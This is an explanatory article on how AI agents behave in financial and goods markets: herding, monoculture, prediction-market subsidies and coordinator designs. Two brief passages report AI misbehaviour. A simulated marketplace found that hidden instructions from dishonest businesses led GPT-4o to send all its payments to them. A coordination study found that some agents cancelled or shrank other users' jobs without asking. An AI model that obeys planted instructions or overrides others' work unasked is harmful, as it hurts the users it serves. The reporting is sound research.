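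In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a report on AI that listed the uniformity of models and the speed of AI among the sources of danger. Their proposals included labels on financial products that use AI and better circuit breakers, the exchange rules that pause trading after a price moves by a set amount. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about AI agents at brokers, including whether the agents make correlated trades and herd, as Wang and Saxena report.

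### Data that supervisors lack

Most of these safeguards need information that no supervisor collects routinely. A participation cap, for example, requires knowing during the day how much agents at all brokers are buying and selling in total. Brokers cannot see each other's orders, and the transaction records that supervisors already receive rarely show whether an agent made the decision.

Kohli suggests that each broker add up its own agents' orders and send the total through a system that reveals only the sum for the whole market, with a little random noise to protect individual clients. The method suits large markets. With data from a million clients, a cap based on the noisy total reduced tail losses as much as one based on the exact total, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23 per cent of days.

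A market-wide total would not show why agents were selling. A supervisor choosing between varied settings and staged orders needs to know how many agents use volatility targets, how many use loss limits, and at what levels. The records of models and data sources that Meng and Chen recommend would help the supervisor judge the danger from a faulty provider or false news. Brokers hold much of this information for the agents they offer. A broker may see only the orders from agents that customers connect from outside, so it would have to ask for the rest when the customer opens the account.

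## Apply the checks where AI agents allocate goods, work and computing power

AI agents also buy, sell and negotiate outside financial markets. A household's agent may hire a plumber, and a laboratory's agent may compete with others for time on a shared computer. Trade is much less likely to stop in these markets, because buyers want what they buy for their own use. Similar agents can still make these markets fragile, but the signs are overloaded suppliers and idle capacity rather than crashing prices.

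### Why owners still trade when their agents agree

Suppose Ines and Jo book hotel rooms through agents that run on the same model and agree on every fact about the hotels. Jo's agent has booked the last room near the beach, and Ines's agent has booked one near the station. The beach room is worth $50 more than the station room to Ines but only $10 more to Jo. If Ines's agent pays Jo's agent $25 to swap, Ines gains $25 and Jo gains $15. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar deal, in which one agent gives up a booking in return for a payment it can spend on something its owner cares about more.

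The no-trade theorem does not rule out this swap, because it assumes that traders start with no mutual gains left to make. In markets for goods and work, new gains from trade appear every day as people get hungry, machines break and deadlines move.

The theorem matters more in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. A company deciding whether to replace a supplier might run one with contracts that pay $1 if the supplier delivers by March. If the agents share a prior and have no stake in the delivery, they may not trade, which would leave the company without a forecast.

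The usual remedy is a market maker that expects to lose money. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) notes that these losses give the traders as a group something to win, so the no-trade theorems no longer apply. The company can cap the loss in advance. With the pricing formula that Galanis used, the market maker can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about $69, on a yes-or-no question if each share pays $1. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the prediction market Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book, which needs no subsidy once enough traders arrive.

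A subsidy pays for trading, but the agents also need different information to share. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) let ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to general questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Mixing two models raised the effective number of forecasters to about 2.3.

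The copies all saw the same question and had no private information, so the market had little to combine. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) treats copies that receive different material as traders with a common prior and private signals. A company that wants a useful forecast should therefore give its agents different documents as well as a subsidy.

### What prices tell people

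Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge that no single person has. Much of this knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such details, so a central planner who relies on statistics cannot take them into account.

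Prices let people respond to facts they have never heard of. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has gone or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know why it became scarce.

This works only if the people who know about the change act on it. Suppose the cafés in a town let copies of one agent order their milk, using a forecast made from public data. The owners know that a street festival will double Saturday's sales. If the agents ask their owners about the week ahead, they order more, and the wholesale price rises, which leads dairies outside the town to send extra milk. Otherwise, orders and prices stay the same and the cafés run out by noon. Share prices can lose private information in a similar way, when better analysis of public data leads investors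 to trade less on what they know privately.

Markets run by people lose a lot of information too. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. A marketplace designer can measure whether agents do better or worse by giving a private fact to a tenth of the owners, letting their agents find it out in the normal way, and checking whether the agents' orders and the market price change.

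### A hundred agents and two suppliers

Suppose 100 identical agents each need one delivery, and two suppliers can make 60 deliveries each, which is enough for everyone. If all the agents follow the same fixed rule, such as choosing the supplier with the higher rating, they all pick the same one. That supplier serves 60 agents and turns 40 away, while the other gets no orders.

If each agent tossed a coin instead, one of the suppliers would get more than 60 orders only about 3.5 per cent of the time. On average, fewer than one customer in a thousand would go unserved.

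Prices can do even better than coin tosses because they influence which owners go to which supplier. Suppose 80 of the owners live nearer to supplier A, and the convenience of using A rather than B is worth between $0 and $8 to them, spread evenly. The other 20 live nearer to B. If A charges $2 more than B, the 20 owners who value A's convenience at less than $2 switch to B, leaving A with 60 orders and B with 40. Those 20 owners lose an average of $1 each in convenience. Coin tosses would send about 40 of A's neighbours to B, at an average loss of $4 each.

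The price splits the orders because the owners differ and their agents have that information. If the owners were all alike, a $2 gap would send all 100 agents to B. Raising the price slightly with every order would solve this, since each agent would pick whichever supplier was cheaper at that moment. If prices changed only once a day, the whole group could switch back and forth between suppliers.

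In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) observed this kind of swing with real language models. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two servers. The larger server could handle six jobs per round and the smaller one could handle two. When the agents were copies of GPT-6 Luna and could see how many requests each server had received in the last round, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten it turned away all switched to the smaller one, and then the eight still waiting all went back to the larger one. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

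In their main test, the larger server had recovered from a failure, and nine agents had one last chance to finish their jobs. The researchers showed all nine a record of a successful request to that server. The nine agents could have completed at most eight jobs. Agents that chose at random, with the best possible odds, would have completed 7.4 on average.

| Model | Jobs completed, no private number | Jobs completed, each agent sees a random number |
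|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.0 | almost no change |

Sol, Luna and Haiku sent nearly every request to the recovered server, while Gemini sent too many to the smaller one. The agents chose at the same time, so this was a common response rather than herding.

The random number helped Sol and Gemini spread out even though it came with no instructions, but only when the agents saw different numbers. When all nine Sol agents in a group saw the same number, they completed only 5.1 jobs. A designer can therefore sometimes reduce crowding by giving agents different inputs, without changing the model. The designer should test this, because Luna and Haiku hardly responded to the number.

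Ross and colleagues found that trading agents' behaviour is correlated, which sets a minimum on the variation in their combined orders, but they left open whether this correlation also occurs outside finance. Ezaki and colleagues show that copies of one model can crowd together outside finance, although they did not test groups that mixed models. Crowding does no harm if there is enough capacity. When only six agents were waiting, or when agents had a second round to try again, sending everyone to the recovered server left no work unfinished that could have been completed.

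### How a more accurate algorithm can make everyone worse off

Similar choices cause another problem when the options differ in quality. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. The firms choose in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, who make independent mistakes, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

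Here is an example calculated with one of the ranking models they use. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The recruiters put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 59 per cent of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires:

| The firm uses | Its rival uses recruiters | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
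| Its own recruiters | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| The algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each firm gets a better result with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 61.7 each, but they would have got 62.1 each if both had kept their recruiters. When the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas separate rankings would give the second firm another chance to find her.

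The loss in this example is under 1 per cent, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4 per cent. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and in one standard model of ranking errors it never occurs. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms that each choose the best source of advice for themselves get at least half the total value of the best arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as every source tends to rank pairs of candidates correctly. If the advice is systematically wrong, the loss has no such limit.

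Shared advice is therefore a fairly small worry when it is slightly better than the alternatives, but a much bigger one when it has a consistent bias.

### Shopping agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, revealed a bias of this kind. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for orders. A customer gained only if the order included everything requested, and gained more at a lower price. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

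When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly achieved the best possible result for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results did not help. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

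With every model, agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and the third hardly ever. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but a business whose cheaper or better offer arrives a few seconds later gets no reward for it. Businesses therefore have more reason to answer quickly than to cut prices or improve their work, and buyers and sellers can learn less from prices about who can do the job at the lowest cost.

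The models also differed in how easily businesses could fool them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, including fake awards and hidden instructions, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. If most customers used one easily fooled model, a single trick would work on nearly all of them.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A marketplace could also remove much of the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute and showing them to the customer's agent together, in random order.

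### One coordinator or many agents

If separate agents crowd together and overlook good offers, a single agent that acts for everyone might do better. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements in four simulated settings. In each, several people wanted more of a shared resource than was available. Either one coordinator received all their requests, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

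| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per person | One agent per person, best remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI computing | 64% | 30% | better than the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Time to test software before a release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person made a special request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

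The separate agents failed in different ways. In the computing task, many did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as groups grew from four people to sixteen. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but often after it had committed to the order. This is Hayek's problem on a small scale, since somebody had the relevant knowledge but it arrived too late to affect the decision.

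Each failure needed its own remedy. An extra agent that ranked everyone's jobs by value helped with the computing budget, and clearer instructions about urgent patients helped at the clinic. For group orders, the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 agents had ignored the special request. With no changes, the agents met the request in 46 per cent of reruns. Letting only a lead agent place the order made little difference, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 per cent.

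The comparison does not show that a coordinator beats a market, because none of the four settings had a price that rose when demand exceeded supply. The users also described their needs honestly. If a real coordinator gives priority to whoever sounds most urgent, everyone has a reason to exaggerate, and the coordinator may not be able to tell. A price discourages exaggeration because users must pay more to ask for more.

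Hayek's objection to central planning is weaker against a language model than against a planner who works from statistics, because a model can read a café owner's message about a street festival. But the owner still has to realise that the festival matters, bother to mention it and trust the coordinator with it. Rival cafés might not want to tell the same agent their plans. A coordinator's mistakes also affect everyone at once, as in a market where all the agents share one bias.

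A coordinator therefore suits a hospital or a research team, where somebody has authority to set priorities and people have little reason to hide their needs. Separate agents suit strangers and competing firms, as long as each agent acts on what its owner wants and knows. If all the agents apply one generic rule, the market has the weaknesses of a single decision-maker without a coordinator's view of the whole market.

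Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions with central rules in which participants make their own decisions. Each user would get the same amount of a virtual currency, and the users' agents would bid for computing power, data or priority. Suppose two researchers have 100 credits each and both want tonight's computer time. One has a deadline tomorrow and bids 60, while the other can wait and bids 20. The first gets tonight's slot, and the second has more credits left to bid for tomorrow's. Their agents can run on the same model and still bid differently, because the bids depend on the owners' deadlines. A researcher who exaggerated tonight's need would have fewer credits for later.

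The proposal is untested. Tomašev and colleagues note that equal budgets would not make the auction fair if some users' agents bid more skilfully than others. People without agents would have no say. They also warn that a crash in a market of agents could spread to the rest of the economy. A separate currency with limits on its exchange for ordinary money would contain some of the damage, but an agent market completely cut off from the human economy would be useless.
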